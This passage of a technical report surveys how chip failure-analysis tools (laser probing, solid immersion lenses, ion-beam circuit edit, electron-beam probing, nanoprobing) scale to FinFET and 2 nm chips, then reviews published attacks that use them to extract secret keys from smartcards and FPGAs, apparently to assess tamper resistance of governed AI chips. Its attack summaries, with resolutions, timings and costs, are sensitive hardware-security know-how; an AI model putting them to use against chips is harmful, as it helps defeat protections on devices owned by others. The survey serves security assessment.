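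So a commercial replacement for electron-beam probing was on sale about two years after Vallett's warning. It was spatially less precise, because an infrared laser cannot focus as finely as an electron beam.

### How small a spot light can make

The smallest distance that a microscope can resolve is roughly

R ≈ 0.61·λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light in air and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus or collect. It is defined as

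NA = n·sin θ

where n is the refractive index of the material around the object and θ is half the angle of the cone. In air n is 1, so NA cannot exceed 1. A good lens with an NA of 0.9 and light of 1064 nm gives

R ≈ 0.61 × 1064 / 0.9 ≈ 720 nm

which agrees with the spot of about 0.7 µm that Barton and colleagues give for optical probing. A shorter wavelength would give a smaller spot, but silicon would absorb it.

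Silicon has a refractive index of about 3.5, so in principle NA could approach 3.5, but the flat back of the die prevents this. Any ray that hits the surface at more than about 17 degrees from the vertical reflects back into the silicon, so the cone of light that gets out has an NA of only 3.5 × sin 17°, or about 1.

A solid immersion lens removes that limit. It is a small dome of silicon or a similar material, pressed flat side down against the polished die so that light passes from one to the other almost as if they were a single piece. In the simplest design, the transistor lies at the centre of the sphere of which the dome is a part. Its light therefore meets the curved surface at a right angle and leaves without bending, and NA increases by a factor of n. In another design, the aplanatic lens, the transistor lies a little beyond the centre and the curved surface also bends the light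 inwards. NA then increases by n², although it still cannot exceed n. With an NA of 3.3, the result is

R ≈ 0.61 × 1064 / 3.3 ≈ 200 nm

The lens also collects more light, which helps detect faint photon emission. The amount collected is proportional to the square of NA, so raising NA from 0.9 to 3.3 gives about 13 times as much.

Inventors had described the solid immersion lens by 1990. Goldberg, Unlu and Ippolito (2001), in *High spatial resolution subsurface microscopy*, applied it to silicon chips, reaching a numerical aperture of 3.4 and resolving details of less than 230 nm through the back of the chip. Wallace (2001), in *Silicon hemisphere nails resolution*, reported that a 10× objective with the lens gave a clearer image than a 100× objective without it. In 2004 Ünlü, Ippolito and colleagues, in *High Resolution Backside Imaging and Thermography using a Numerical Aperture Increasing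 Lens*, reported a resolution of about 200 nm. By 2008 Boit and colleagues treated the lens as a standard technique.

An aplanatic lens is harder to use than an ordinary lens because it gives a sharp image only if the silicon has the thickness for which the lens was made. An error of a few micrometres is enough to blur the image. Polishing is typically accurate to about 5 µm, and a die in its package can warp by tens of micrometres. Vigil and colleagues used a mirror that changes shape to correct the blur from an 11 µm error.

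The table compares both spot sizes with the gate pitches WikiChip lists for Intel's processes. A value above 1 means the spot covers more than one gate where transistors are packed as tightly as possible.

| Intel process | Year | Gate pitch | Gates across a 720 nm spot | Gates across a 200 nm spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | 336 nm | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 260 nm | 2.8 | 0.8 |
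| 65 nm | 2005 | 220 nm | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 160 nm | 4.5 | 1.3 |

An ordinary lens was too coarse to separate neighbouring gates at 130 nm. The solid immersion lens could separate them down to 65 nm but not at 45 nm. Boit and Scholz put the limit for an ordinary microscope lower, at 120 nm, perhaps because many transistors are further apart than the minimum spacing.

Boit and colleagues wrote in 2008 that on the smallest chips infrared methods could find the area of interest but no longer the exact transistor, even with the lens. But Chambers shows an advanced Nvidia processor imaged with an NA of 3.3 and says 1064 nm probing is still very useful. A blurred spot can be enough when the engineer knows the layout and can choose a test in which only one of the transistors under the laser switches.

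### Circuit edit from the front

A focused ion beam machine fires gallium ions at the chip, and each ion knocks atoms out of the surface. The operator scans the beam over a small rectangle until it has cut through the insulator and, if intended, the wire below. The beam alone cuts slowly, and some of the material it removes settles on the walls of the hole, where metal can cause a short circuit.

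Gas-assisted etching helps with both problems. A nozzle releases a gas such as xenon difluoride close to the chip, and where the beam strikes, the gas reacts with the silicon:

Si + 2 XeF₂ → SiF₄ + 2 Xe

Both products are gases, so they leave the hole. According to Barton and colleagues, the reaction speeds up the removal of silicon, tungsten and insulator more than tenfold, but not the removal of aluminium. An operator can therefore clear the insulator off an aluminium wire with less risk of cutting into the wire.

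To add a wire, the operator switches to a gas whose molecules contain a metal such as tungsten or platinum. The beam breaks up the molecules on the surface, and the metal stays behind. To join two wires, the operator opens a hole to each, fills the holes with metal and deposits a strip between them. When milling from the front of the chip, the operator knows when to stop because the signal from the surface changes as the beam passes from insulator to metal.

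Seiko Instruments and Micrion introduced the first commercial focused ion beam machines in the mid-1980s, according to *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit* (Livengood, Tan and colleagues, 2011). Intel depended on the technique at the launch of its 486 processor in April 1989. The chips that Andy Grove, Intel's chief executive, demonstrated on stage had a design fault that had kept them from working at all, and Intel had repaired each one by cutting a wire in the second metal layer and depositing a tungsten strip 400 µm long.

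### Circuit edit from the back

Flip-chip packages put several hundred micrometres of silicon between the ion beam and the wires. Antoniou, in *FIB technology keeps pace with process and packaging developments*, compared editing a circuit this way to "attempting brain surgery through a patient's feet" and recalled that circuit editing of such chips almost vanished. The first ion-beam machine for flip chips, which Livengood and colleagues date to 1996, had an infrared microscope inside the vacuum chamber because the ion beam shows only the surface, and the back of a die is featureless.

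Once the lid is off and the die is thinner, the operator finds landmarks in the circuit with the infrared microscope and matches them to the design files, so that software can steer the beam to the right place. The beam then mills a trench over the target. Antoniou's system used a strong beam and plenty of gas to mill a trench measuring 100 by 200 µm and 230 µm deep in about 20 minutes.

Knowing when to stop is harder from the back than from the front, because the beam cuts through the same material all the way down. The operator can focus the microscope on the floor of the trench and then on the circuit, and work out the remaining thickness from the distance between the two positions. Closer to the circuit, the operator can shine light on the chip and measure the current it produces, which depends on how much silicon is left. *Control of localized access to circuitry through the backside*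 describes this method.

Boit and colleagues use features visible in the chip to tell when to stop milling. They first mill a trench 200 µm square until the wells appear, which are regions of differently treated silicon that contain some of the transistors. The wells stand out because they are at a slightly different voltage from the silicon around them. They then mill a smaller trench inside the first until they see the insulator between neighbouring transistors, which leaves 300 to 400 nm of silicon. Finally, they coat the trench floor with insulator so that new wires do not short to the silicon, and cut and join connections as they would from the front of the chip.

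From the back, unlike from the front, the beam can reach the source or drain of any transistor, including those that no metal wire touches. A contact of 1 by 0.2 µm adds about 300 ohms, against several thousand for the transistor itself, so the circuit usually still works. Boit and colleagues also tested oversized trenches and found that the transistors and circuits worked almost as before. Layers of metal on the front therefore do little to protect a circuit from someone who can work from the back.

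Ion beams improved more slowly than chips shrank. Livengood and Tan report in *Circuit Edit Nanomachining Study using Ne+ & He+ Focused Ion Beam* (2014) that features became 36 times smaller between the 500 nm and 14 nm generations, while gallium beams became only about 6 times finer. They also report that the range of possible edits had been shrinking for several generations. The figure of 36 compares node names, so it overstates how much the wires shrank. The holes cut for edits also don't have to be as small as the smallest feature. Livengood and colleagues reported that these holes had been three to four times that size in the past, and expected the 22 nm generation to need holes of about 70 nm.

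The thin silicon left by a backside edit was also useful for probing, because visible light and electrons can pass through a layer a few hundred nanometres thick, and the chip still works when thinned this far. Boit and colleagues reported that a ten-year-old electron-beam prober had read signals from 90 nm transistors through such a layer, and that the method could clearly be developed to reach finer resolution than infrared light could offer.

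## Smaller than the beam: FinFET chips from 14 nm to 3 nm, 2011 to 2022

In 2011 Intel announced that its 22 nm chips would use a new kind of transistor called the FinFET, and other leading manufacturers followed. Current in a FinFET flows through a thin upright fin instead of the flat strip at the silicon surface used in older transistors. The gate wraps around three sides of the fin, so it can shut off the current more completely. This allowed manufacturers to keep shrinking transistors until both beams engineers used from the back of the chip were too coarse. One infrared laser spot covered several transistors, and the gallium ions used for circuit edit could damage silicon over distances close to the spacing of the finest wires.

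Engineers could still find faults and read signals, at first by improving their laser techniques and then by returning to electron beams. They could also dissect a failed chip to find the cause, but they needed nanoprobing to know where to cut. Circuit edit fell furthest behind. Operators have edited 7 nm chips where the layout leaves enough room, but they have published little about how often these edits succeed.

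### Several transistors under one laser spot

Engineers from AMD and the Singapore University of Technology and Design probed a 7 nm chip with a 1064 nm laser in *Super-resolution laser probing of integrated circuits using algorithmic methods* (Ravikumar, Chin and colleagues, 2022). A solid immersion lens with a numerical aperture of 2.9 focused the laser to a spot about 183 nm across, which covers three gates in a row at the gate pitch of TSMC's N7 process. The logic cell they examined (a group of transistors that together perform one logic operation) measured 670 by 480 nm and contained more than 40 transistors.

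The reflected light therefore mixed signals from several transistors, an effect called crosstalk. A digital signal should have two levels, but these waveforms had more, and they changed noticeably when the engineers moved the laser by only 32 nm. The engineers also had trouble telling where the laser was pointing. They would normally work this out by matching the image to the design files, but this image was too blurred to show even the boundaries between blocks of transistors. Ravikumar and colleagues wrote that searches for defects had become arduous and that failure analysis succeeded less often.

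### Shorter wavelengths

People in the field had expected this. *ISTFA 2015 Contactless Fault Isolation User Group*, published in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, describes a meeting where many wondered whether existing optical methods would still work on chips from 22 to 10 nm. Christian Boit told the meeting that infrared light with a silicon lens was good enough only for processes coarser than 20 nm. The numerical aperture was close to its limit, so engineers could get a smaller spot only by using a shorter wavelength.

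Silicon absorbs visible light strongly. At 650 nm, Boit gave an absorption depth of about 3.5 µm, the distance over which the light falls to 37 per cent of its strength. The light has to go in and come out again, so the share that survives a layer of thickness d (in micrometres) is

exp(−2d / 3.5)

This gives about 0.3 per cent for a 10 µm layer and 0.001 per cent for a 20 µm layer. The polished back surface of the die also reflects a lot of light straight into the detector, which can drown out the faint signal from the transistors.

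In *Contactless visible light probing for nanoscale ICs through 10 μm bulk silicon* (2015), Boit, Lohrke and colleagues dealt with the reflection by using a confocal microscope, in which a pinhole blocks most light from outside the layer in focus. With a 633 nm laser, they got a good image of a 60 nm chip through 10 µm of silicon, a very faint one through 20 µm and none through 30 µm. The 10 µm image was 1.68 times as sharp as one taken with 1150 nm infrared light. They also read a slow electrical signal through 10.9 µm of silicon, though they had to average a million repetitions and used large test transistors from a 120 nm process.

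A silicon lens would absorb visible light too, so they proposed one made of gallium phosphide and estimated that it could allow a resolution of nearly 60 nm. By their rule of thumb, optical analysis needs a resolution of six to eight times the number in the node's name, so 60 nm would be enough for a 10 nm chip. A year later, Eiles and Pardy (2016), in *Visible Laser Probing (VLP) with GaP Solid Immersion Lens*, reported the finest laser probing so far. The two Intel engineers used a gallium phosphide lens and a 577 nm laser to resolve a pitch of 110 nm, which by the same rule would be enough for processes of about 14 to 18 nm.

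The sharper image also required riskier preparation. According to *Thermal Exposure Effects of Backside Thinned Flip-Chip Device on Visible Light Probing* (2018), engineers had to thin the silicon to 1 or 2 µm for a 577 nm laser and 3 to 5 µm for a 785 nm laser. The lens had to touch the die over an area about half a millimetre wide, but the resin under the die could shrink, leaving a pattern of bumps in the thinned silicon matching the solder joints below. Visible light also frees electrons in the silicon, which makes the signal worse. In 2023 *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* still described thinning to below 5 µm as "highly challenging and risky". Thermo Fisher Scientific says its visible-light prober for chips below 10 nm does not need ultra-thin silicon.

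### Separating the signals with the design files

Ravikumar and colleagues kept the infrared laser and used software to work out which transistor produced which part of the signal. They started from the cell's layout and estimated, on a grid of 1 nm squares, how strongly each part of each transistor would change the reflected light. They then simulated the electrical test to find out which parts were on at each moment. From these two maps they predicted the waveform for a laser centred at any point (x₀, y₀):

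P(x₀, y₀, t) ∝ ∬ M(x, y) · T(x, y, t) · L(x − x₀, y − y₀) dx dy

Here M is the strength of each part's effect, T is its electrical state at time t, and L is the brightness of the laser spot, which fades smoothly from the centre. The point whose predicted waveform best matches the measured one shows where the laser was really pointing. This estimate was accurate to within 10 nm at the best spots, and to 16 and 34 nm at two others. The method works because neighbouring transistors switch at different times, so it is less accurate where several switch together.

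To isolate one signal, they simulated the waveform that everything else under the spot would produce, and subtracted it:

R(t) = W(t) − c · S(t)

W is the measured waveform, S is the simulated background, and the software chooses the number c so that the remainder R falls as cleanly as possible into two levels. The result had correlations with the expected signal of 97 and 90 per cent for two of the larger connections, but only 59 per cent for a connection made up of two gates, each about 10 nm wide and long.

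They also tried the method on a faulty 7 nm microprocessor. The tester had narrowed the problem to one cell, and they simulated more than 20 possible short circuits inside it. The waveform of a healthy cell correlated 84 per cent with the measurement, and the waveform for one of the shorts correlated 96 per cent. When they stripped the chip and put needles on the suspected transistor, they found that short.

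The software needs the cell's layout, an electrical model of its transistors and the exact test pattern. Chipmakers have all of these, but an attacker may not. According to Electronic Device Failure Analysis, even chipmakers find it hard to match an optical image to the layout, because newer design rules make layouts more uniform and leave fewer landmarks. The programme of ASM International's *51st International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2025) still included a paper on this kind of alignment for processes below 5 nm and several on laser probing.

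### The return of the electron beam

In 2015 Boit and colleagues argued that only optical methods could debug FinFETs built in ordinary silicon. The industry had once expected to build its smallest transistors in a very thin film of silicon on top of an insulator. Engineers could then have etched away the silicon below, stopping at the insulator, and read the signals with an electron beam. FinFETs made the thin film unnecessary, and ordinary silicon has no insulating layer at which to stop the etch.

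Intel's engineers got the electron beam to work anyway, using instruments the company had built itself. *Electron beam probing of active advanced FinFET circuit with fin level resolution* (2018) reported measurements on fully working 14 and 10 nm chips, in which the beam picked out details smaller than a single fin. *High Spatial and Energy Resolution Fault Isolation by Electron Beam Probing* (Joshi, Tong and colleagues, 2020) described how Intel had adapted the laser methods to its electron beam. Engineers could record waveforms, see which transistors were on and map switching frequencies, all much more sharply than with light. They also used the beam on memory arrays and metal wires.

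Other companies can now buy a similar instrument. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor failure analysis using electron beam probing* lists a resolution of under 20 nm for the company's Meridian EX prober, compared with 150 nm for lasers. Thermo Fisher sells the prober, but Intel's success at the level of single fins makes these figures credible. The table compares the three methods with the gate pitches of TSMC's processes.

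| Method | Resolution | Gates covered, N7 | Gates covered, N5 | Gates covered, N3E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared laser (Ravikumar and colleagues) | 183 nm | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Visible laser (Eiles and Pardy) | 110 nm | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Electron beam (Thermo Fisher Scientific) | under 20 nm | under 0.4 | under 0.4 | under 0.5 |

Because gate pitch has shrunk so little, the laser worked only slightly less well at 3 nm than at 7 nm, and the electron beam is still finer than it needs to be.

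The electron beam came back late, though. Intel published its results four years after its 14 nm process reached the market, although its engineers may have used the tools earlier. The electron beam is also less convenient than a laser. Electronic Device Failure Analysis listed the drawbacks in 2023: it needs a lot of sample preparation and a vacuum chamber, the chip is hard to cool inside the chamber, and the tester can't be docked directly. Kirby and Gu show a test head attached to the chamber of Thermo Fisher's prober, so at least one maker has worked on the docking problem.

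### What limits an ion beam

An ion beam has to change one part of a circuit and leave the rest working, whereas a probe only has to read it. *Patterning in an Imperfect World* (Scheffler, Livengood and colleagues, 2016), presented that November, covered the limits of focused ion beams at the 14 nm node. The paper came from Intel, which had relied on circuit edit since 1989, and Fibics, a Canadian company. Two of its co-authors, Phaneuf and Lagarec, later explained in *Bits, Bandwidth, and Beam Placement Accuracy* (2023) that the work was about how well a machine can place and control its beam when it edits advanced circuits.

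Phaneuf and Lagarec also discussed what causes placement errors in electron and ion microscopes generally. The machine converts digital numbers into the voltages that steer its beam, so the beam can only go to a fixed set of positions. If the machine uses 16-bit numbers, there are 65,536 positions along each side of the work area, which puts them about 1.5 nm apart when that side is 100 µm long. In practice the steps are uneven, electrical noise moves the beam, and the beam can lag behind its instructions if the operator scans too fast. Better electronics and calibration can reduce all these errors, so limits measured on one generation of machines may not hold for the next.

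Two days after Scheffler's talk, Greenzweig, Drezner and Raveh (2016), in *Focused Ion Beam Technology Challenges for Circuit Edit*, described a problem that is harder to fix. An operator who mills down through layers of wiring has to stop at the right layer while most of its metal is still there. The operator watches an image made from the electrons that the ions knock out of the surface, but the same ions also remove material. Suppose that every dimension of the chip shrinks by a factor s from one generation to the next. A usable image needs the same number of ions per pixel, but each pixel now has only s² times the area, so the beam digs 1/s² times as deep while it forms the image. The metal layer is also thinner, by the factor s. The share of the layer that the operator uses up to get one image therefore grows by

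1/s² × 1/s = 1/s³

With s at about 0.7, that is a factor of nearly 3 per generation, or about 25 over three. Greenzweig and colleagues, also at Intel, wrote that the problem was "now at the feasibility limit". They suggested collecting more of the electrons, or switching to ions that knock out more electrons for each atom they remove.

Intel tried several other ions. Tan, Hallstein and colleagues used neon to cut a trench through the back of a 22 nm chip and stop at the fins and gates, but warned that neon also had limitations (*Exploring Neon GFIS Nano-Machining Applications in Circuit Edit*). Greenzweig, Livengood and colleagues tried a beam of laser-cooled caesium ions in *Cs Ion Coldbeam Suitability for Circuit Edit and Additional Nanomachining Applications*. They reported that circuit edit had been losing "critical performance capability" on Intel's 10 and 7 nm processes, in both the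 precision of the cuts and the sharpness and clarity of the image. They made the first successful edits with caesium on Intel's 10 nm processors, and the beam did not harm 14 nm transistors in their tests. Depositing new wires needed more work, because three-quarters of the atoms in an early tungsten deposit were carbon.

### The width of the beam and the size of the edit

A gallium ion beam can be much narrower than the smallest hole it can cut. Scott, Lundquist and Malik wrote in *Novel Pulsed Spot Milling Technique to Extend Gallium Ion Beam Technology* that processes beyond 32 nm, with wires less than 100 nm apart, would need an ion beam narrower than 5 nm. Gallium machines come close to that. Lecture slides by Baas at the University of California, Davis, quote a specification from the service laboratory EAG with a resolution of 4 to 5 nm, but a placement accuracy of about 20 nm. EAG's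 *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) puts the smallest possible hole at 100 by 100 nm, with a depth of up to 20 times its width.

| Quantity | Size | Compared with N7's finest metal pitch (40 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam resolution | 4–5 nm | about 0.1 |
| Placement accuracy | about 20 nm | 0.5 |
| Smallest hole | 100 nm | 2.5 |

A hole of that size over the finest wires of a 7 nm chip would cut two or three of them. The beam also damages material outside the hole, because gallium ions at the usual energy of 30 kiloelectronvolts (keV) travel a few tens of nanometres into silicon before they stop, disrupting the crystal on the way. According to Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution*, FinFETs are more vulnerable to this damage than older transistors because their insulating layers are thinner.

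EAG Laboratories says the smallest hole is already too big to reach the target directly in most 28 and 20 nm designs. Its operators therefore work in stages, cutting smaller windows inside a larger opening before making the edit. EAG says this is possible on any process, "even cutting-edge ones", as long as the operator can find a spot with enough clearance.

That condition is easier to meet than it sounds. A signal usually runs through several layers of wiring, and the upper layers are coarser. Cutting the signal anywhere stops it, so the operator needs only one accessible place. A designer who wants to protect the signal by crowding it with other wires has to do so along its whole length. Sometimes, though, the operator has to change a particular transistor or join two particular wires, and there may be no suitable spot to do it.

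### Published edits on FinFET chips

In 2017 Herschbein, Scrudato and colleagues at the foundry GlobalFoundries asked, in *Exploring the Physical Limits of Gallium-based Focused Ion Beam*, whether an operator could cut a large transistor in two with a gallium beam and have both halves work normally. *FinFET Transistor Output Drive Performance Modification by Focused Ion Beam* (2020) described a similarly delicate operation on a 12 nm chip, where a driver transistor that was too strong caused a timing error. Operators trimmed away half of the transistor's area from underneath, and the error disappeared, as the designers' model had predicted.

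EAG Laboratories reported in 2020 that it had successfully edited 7 nm chips for customers who were still developing their products. It acknowledged that many experts thought circuit edit was no longer feasible below 20 nm. Customers keep asking for edits because, by EAG's figures, an edit takes hours and costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, while a new batch of wafers takes six to eight weeks and costs $5 million to $10 million.

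Others worked on reducing the damage the beam does. Wong, Sidorov and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Dose Delivery of Low-Beam Energy STI Exposure on FinFET Devices*, used a low-energy gallium beam to uncover the insulation between the transistors of a working 7 nm chip from the back, with almost no effect on how the chip worked. Because a low-energy beam does less damage, the operator can safely open a larger window and see enough landmarks to match the chip to its design files, but the image is poorer. *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* (2022) describes a compromise in which the operator uncovers the insulation at 5 keV, deposits a protective layer, and then switches to 30 keV for the edit. The transistors' electrical behaviour changed only slightly in tests, and the paper includes an edit on a 7 nm chip.

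Some of Wong's co-authors worked at Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design company. One of them was Haimson, whose *Low kV Backside Circuit Edit Workflow* presents the low-energy method as a general practice for advanced chips. A company without its own foundry can therefore do this kind of work, at least with the toolmaker's help and its own design files.

None of these accounts gives the number of failed attempts. Niles and Kee (2010) reported in *Success! Case Studies of 90+% Yield for 65nm/40nm Full-Thickness Backside Circuit Edit* that more than 90 per cent of their edits from the back of 65 and 40 nm chips had succeeded. The 7 nm reports include no comparable figure, so it is unclear how far the success rate has fallen. Akerson (2023), a Thermo Fisher employee, says only that even experts sometimes fail, in the primer *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*.

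The evidence is weaker for 5 and 3 nm. Thermo Fisher Scientific advertises a newer machine, the Centrios HX, for "today's leading-edge devices". Its beam is finer and works at lower energy and current. Tool developers have also presented methods meant for 5 and 3 nm products. This suggests that customers want such edits, but it doesn't show how often the edits work. In 2023 Electronic Device Failure Analysis still listed better images of small structures, better control of the gases and better deposition of metal and insulator among the needs of circuit edit.

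### Taking the chip apart

Engineers who dissect a failed chip have to cut in exactly the right place, and smaller transistors leave less room for error. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* reports that more than 90 per cent of dissections typically used to find the cause without nanoprobing. At the most advanced nodes the figure is below 5 per cent, but engineers who use nanoprobing first can bring it back above 90 per cent. The company sells nanoprobers and does not say how many cases the figures are based on. The decline is still plausible, because an optical search that ends with a spot a few hundred nanometres wide leaves too many transistors to choose from.

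Nanoprobing had to improve. In *Optical Fault Isolation and Nanoprobing Techniques for the 10 nm Technology Node*, Rahman, Ganguly and colleagues (2015) tried the best available optical and nanoprobing tools on Intel's test chips. They found the results promising but wrote that 7 nm would need better tools. Many older nanoprobers cannot place their needles precisely enough for current chips. Thermo Fisher's latest model places up to eight needles on a circuit and images them with an electron beam of less than 200 electronvolts to limit damage.

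The engineer first has to remove the wiring evenly, layer by layer, without damaging the transistors underneath. Laboratories do this with a beam of xenon ions from a plasma source, which can clear a wide area, and a gas that helps metal and insulator wear away at the same rate. Engineers have used this method to strip and nanoprobe 5 nm chips. According to Electronic Device Failure Analysis, it works less well on thick copper in the upper layers and in places where wires are dense on one side and sparse on the other.

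The electron microscope that guides the needles can also alter the transistors. Electrons get trapped in the thin insulator around the gate and change the voltage at which the transistor switches, or cause it to leak. An engineer may then mistake this damage for the original defect. Heinemann and Reichel (2025), in *Avoiding SEM-Induced Device Degradation Through Semi-Blind Nanoprobing*, studied the effect on 22 nm transistors built on a buried insulator, because these are especially sensitive to it. Ordinary FinFETs can drain some of the charge into the silicon below, so the effect on them may be smaller. Heinemann and Reichel found little public data on newer chips, since companies keep most of what they know in internal procedures.

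### Gate-all-around transistors

The next transistor design, gate-all-around, adds to the difficulty. The current flows through thin horizontal sheets of silicon, and Electronic Device Failure Analysis reported in 2023 that the surrounding metal gate hides these sheets from light completely. Laser methods might still work, because the light can probably reach the source and drain at either end. The outlook for photon emission was worse, because the transistors emit light at wavelengths of 1200 nm and above, which limits the resolution to about 240 nm.

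According to the same roadmap, engineers might no longer be able to locate defects inside a gate-all-around structure with existing methods. A year later Kirby and Gu described how to do it by cutting out a thin slice of the transistor and placing needles on its individual sheets. Laboratories have since also analysed complete circuits. *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* presents three cases from 2 nm chips: a circuit that serves a memory array, a chain of 100 inverters and a frequency divider. Engineers combined photon emission with nanoprobing and electron-beam images to locate the defects.

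## Security researchers use the debug tools against chips, 1996 to 2026

Chipmakers can trace faults in 2 nm chips, but researchers who publish attacks have mostly used the same tools on much older chips. The most advanced chip from which they have reported extracting a secret key was a 20 nm product, in 2018, when foundries were already making 7 nm chips. If small features caused this gap, they would also help protect a governed AI chip. But the gap could also be due to researchers' budgets, their choice of chips, or unpublished results from better-funded laboratories.

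### Smartcards and microcontrollers

Companies relied on small features for security long before anyone proposed governed AI chips. In 1986 Ross Anderson, then working for a bank, asked a smartcard salesman why the cards were secure, and the salesman replied that the machinery for making them cost $20 million. According to *Tamper Resistance*, industry executives later told Anderson that until about 1995 they had relied on the small size of the chips, secret designs and the difficulty of getting chip-testing tools.

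Satellite television gave people a reason to break into chips. Each subscriber received a smartcard that computed the keys for the channels they had paid for. In Ireland and Canada, no law yet banned the sale of forged cards. Once broadcasters had blocked the easiest tricks, pirates opened the cards and placed needles on the chips' wiring. By the late 1990s, some were paying commercial laboratories to reconstruct the circuits. One manufacturer had already added a mesh of sensor wires above the circuit in 1995, so that the chip would overwrite its keys if anyone broke a wire, but attackers with a focused ion beam could bypass the mesh.

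Anderson and Markus Kuhn published an early academic survey of such attacks in 1996. In 2002 Anderson's Cambridge colleague Sergei Skorobogatov reported reading the memory of a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, with a laser mounted on a cheap microscope. The leading process was then 130 nm, whereas *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, 2018) gives 900 nm as an example of the processes used to make the microcontrollers in this early work. In *Semi-invasive attacks* (2005), Skorobogatov also used light to change the contents of memory and the state of individual transistors.

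The Cambridge researchers kept working on old chips even when much newer ones were available. In *Is Hardware Security prepared for unexpected discoveries?* (2018), Skorobogatov used a laser cutter and needles to extract the memory of a smartcard from the early 2000s. The smartcard's chip was made on an 800 nm process, while the leading process in 2018 was 7 nm.

A second experiment in the same paper matters more for governed AI chips. Skorobogatov opened the chip in a security token, a pocket device that generates login codes, with its battery connected, and the token still worked afterwards. The token's memory loses the signing key if the power fails for more than a few seconds, and engineers had commonly believed that nobody could open such a chip while it was running. Skorobogatov did not read the key, but the result weakens the assumption that opening a package always destroys a key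 that depends on continuous power.

Smartcard researchers also had few advanced targets. According to Anderson's chapter, most smartcards current in 2019 were made at about 90 nm and the smallest at about 65 nm, although the three large vendors had announced 40 nm products. The leading process that year was 7 nm, so a researcher attacking the latest smartcard was working on a process more than ten years old.

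### Boit's warning about debug access

Failure-analysis specialists at a university in Berlin warned about the security risks of their own profession's tools. *Security Risks Posed by Modern IC Debug and Diagnosis Tools* (Boit, Helfmeier and Kerst, 2013) raised the subject at a conference on attacks that induce faults in chips. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* (Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, 2014), from the same university's failure-analysis and security groups, dealt with circuits that derive a key from tiny random differences between chips. Designers had hoped that such a key would be hard to steal because the chip never stores it permanently.

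In *From IC Debug to Hardware Security Risk*, a 2016 failure-analysis conference paper, Boit and colleagues made the general case that chips are vulnerable from the back. Boit and Scholz made the same argument that year in an editorial for *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*. Smartcard makers had protected the front of the chip with a grid that alerts the circuit if someone removes it, but an attacker working from the back never touches the grid. No wires block the transistors from that side either, so their signals are easier to compare and an attacker can read memory more reliably.

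Boit and Scholz concluded in Electronic Device Failure Analysis that only protection on the back of the chip would solve the problem. But a shield there would have to connect to the circuits on the front, which they considered almost impossible, or very expensive.

Their limit of 120 nm for ordinary microscopes came from Boit's rule of thumb, with the resolution at about eight times the number in the node's name. For infrared light that resolves about 1 µm, this gives

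1,000 nm / 8 = 125 nm

With a solid immersion lens that resolves 200 nm, the same estimate gives 25 nm. University of Florida's *Lecture 18 Optical Inspection Principle* (2021), which draws on the 2016 conference paper, puts the best resolution of an ordinary lens at about 500 nm, which would make the limit about 60 nm. All these figures assume that the attacker has to tell neighbouring transistors apart, but experiments soon showed that attackers often don't need to.

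### Lasers against programmable chips

Most of the Berlin experiments used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures by loading a file called a bitstream. The bitstream can contain valuable designs, so manufacturers let buyers encrypt it and store the key in the chip.

In 2016, when the leading process was 14 nm, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues used optical probing to read secret data from a 60 nm FPGA (*No Place to Hide*). They believed that nobody had used the technique against a secure chip before. They had put the target, a key-generating circuit, on the chip themselves, so the experiment did not show that the method would work on a commercial product whose design they did not know.

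Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues answered that doubt in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (2017). They again used optical probing, attacking the built-in decryption of a common 28 nm FPGA, and obtained the decrypted bitstream. Foundries had reached 10 nm by then. The optical work and the reverse engineering took less than 10 working days, and the chip needed no polishing or other preparation.

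Tajik and colleagues used a microscope that resolved only about 1 µm, although Boit and Scholz's editorial estimated that a 28 nm chip should need a resolution of about 220 nm. They wrote that they had debunked "the myth that small technology sizes are unsusceptible to optical attacks". An attacker who wants one signal only has to find a spot where that signal stands out, which can be much easier than distinguishing every transistor.

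A year later, Lohrke and colleagues used laser stimulation to extract the 256-bit key from a 20 nm Xilinx FPGA. They needed about 7 hours to develop the attack, and could then extract a key in less than 15 minutes. An automatic script read every bit correctly in tests with seven keys. Because only the battery-powered key memory was on, the chip's defences against other attacks could not respond. Based on a rental price of $300 an hour, including an operator, the team estimated that the attack cost $2,100 to develop and about $75 for each further key.

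The target was less advanced than "20 nm" suggests, though. Each key memory cell measured about 2.8 by 3.1 µm, almost 100 times the area of an ordinary memory cell on that process (roughly 0.3 by 0.3 µm). The designers probably made the key cells this large because they wanted reliable memory that would not drain the battery. Lohrke and colleagues estimated that a better lens would let the attack work down to 5 nm if key cells shrank in proportion to the process, but warned that FinFETs might respond to the laser differently. They also estimated that even with a recent solid immersion lens, the attack could only read cells down to about 470 nm across, which would rule out the ordinary memory on the same 20 nm chip.

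Chip designers also try to protect keys by splitting each secret value into several random parts, a defence called masking. An attacker who reads only some of the parts learns nothing about the value. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* showed in 2020 that an attacker could defeat masking by using a laser to record the state of all the relevant storage cells at one moment. The experiment recovered full encryption keys from masked designs on a 60 nm FPGA, when the leading process was 5 nm.

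In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*, Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues (2021) addressed a different obstacle, the attacker's ignorance of the chip's layout. They trained neural networks on laser images of chips whose keys they had set themselves, and the networks learned to predict unknown keys in other chips of the same type. The researchers didn't have to specify where the key was or how to interpret the images. The targets were the key memory of a 20 nm FPGA, the storage cells of a 60 nm FPGA and the memory of a 180 nm microcontroller. The foundries' most advanced process at the time was 5 nm.

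Krachenfels and colleagues also explained that protecting the key memory may not be enough, because a chip usually has to load a key into ordinary storage cells to use it, and an attacker can target those cells instead.

### Results since 2021

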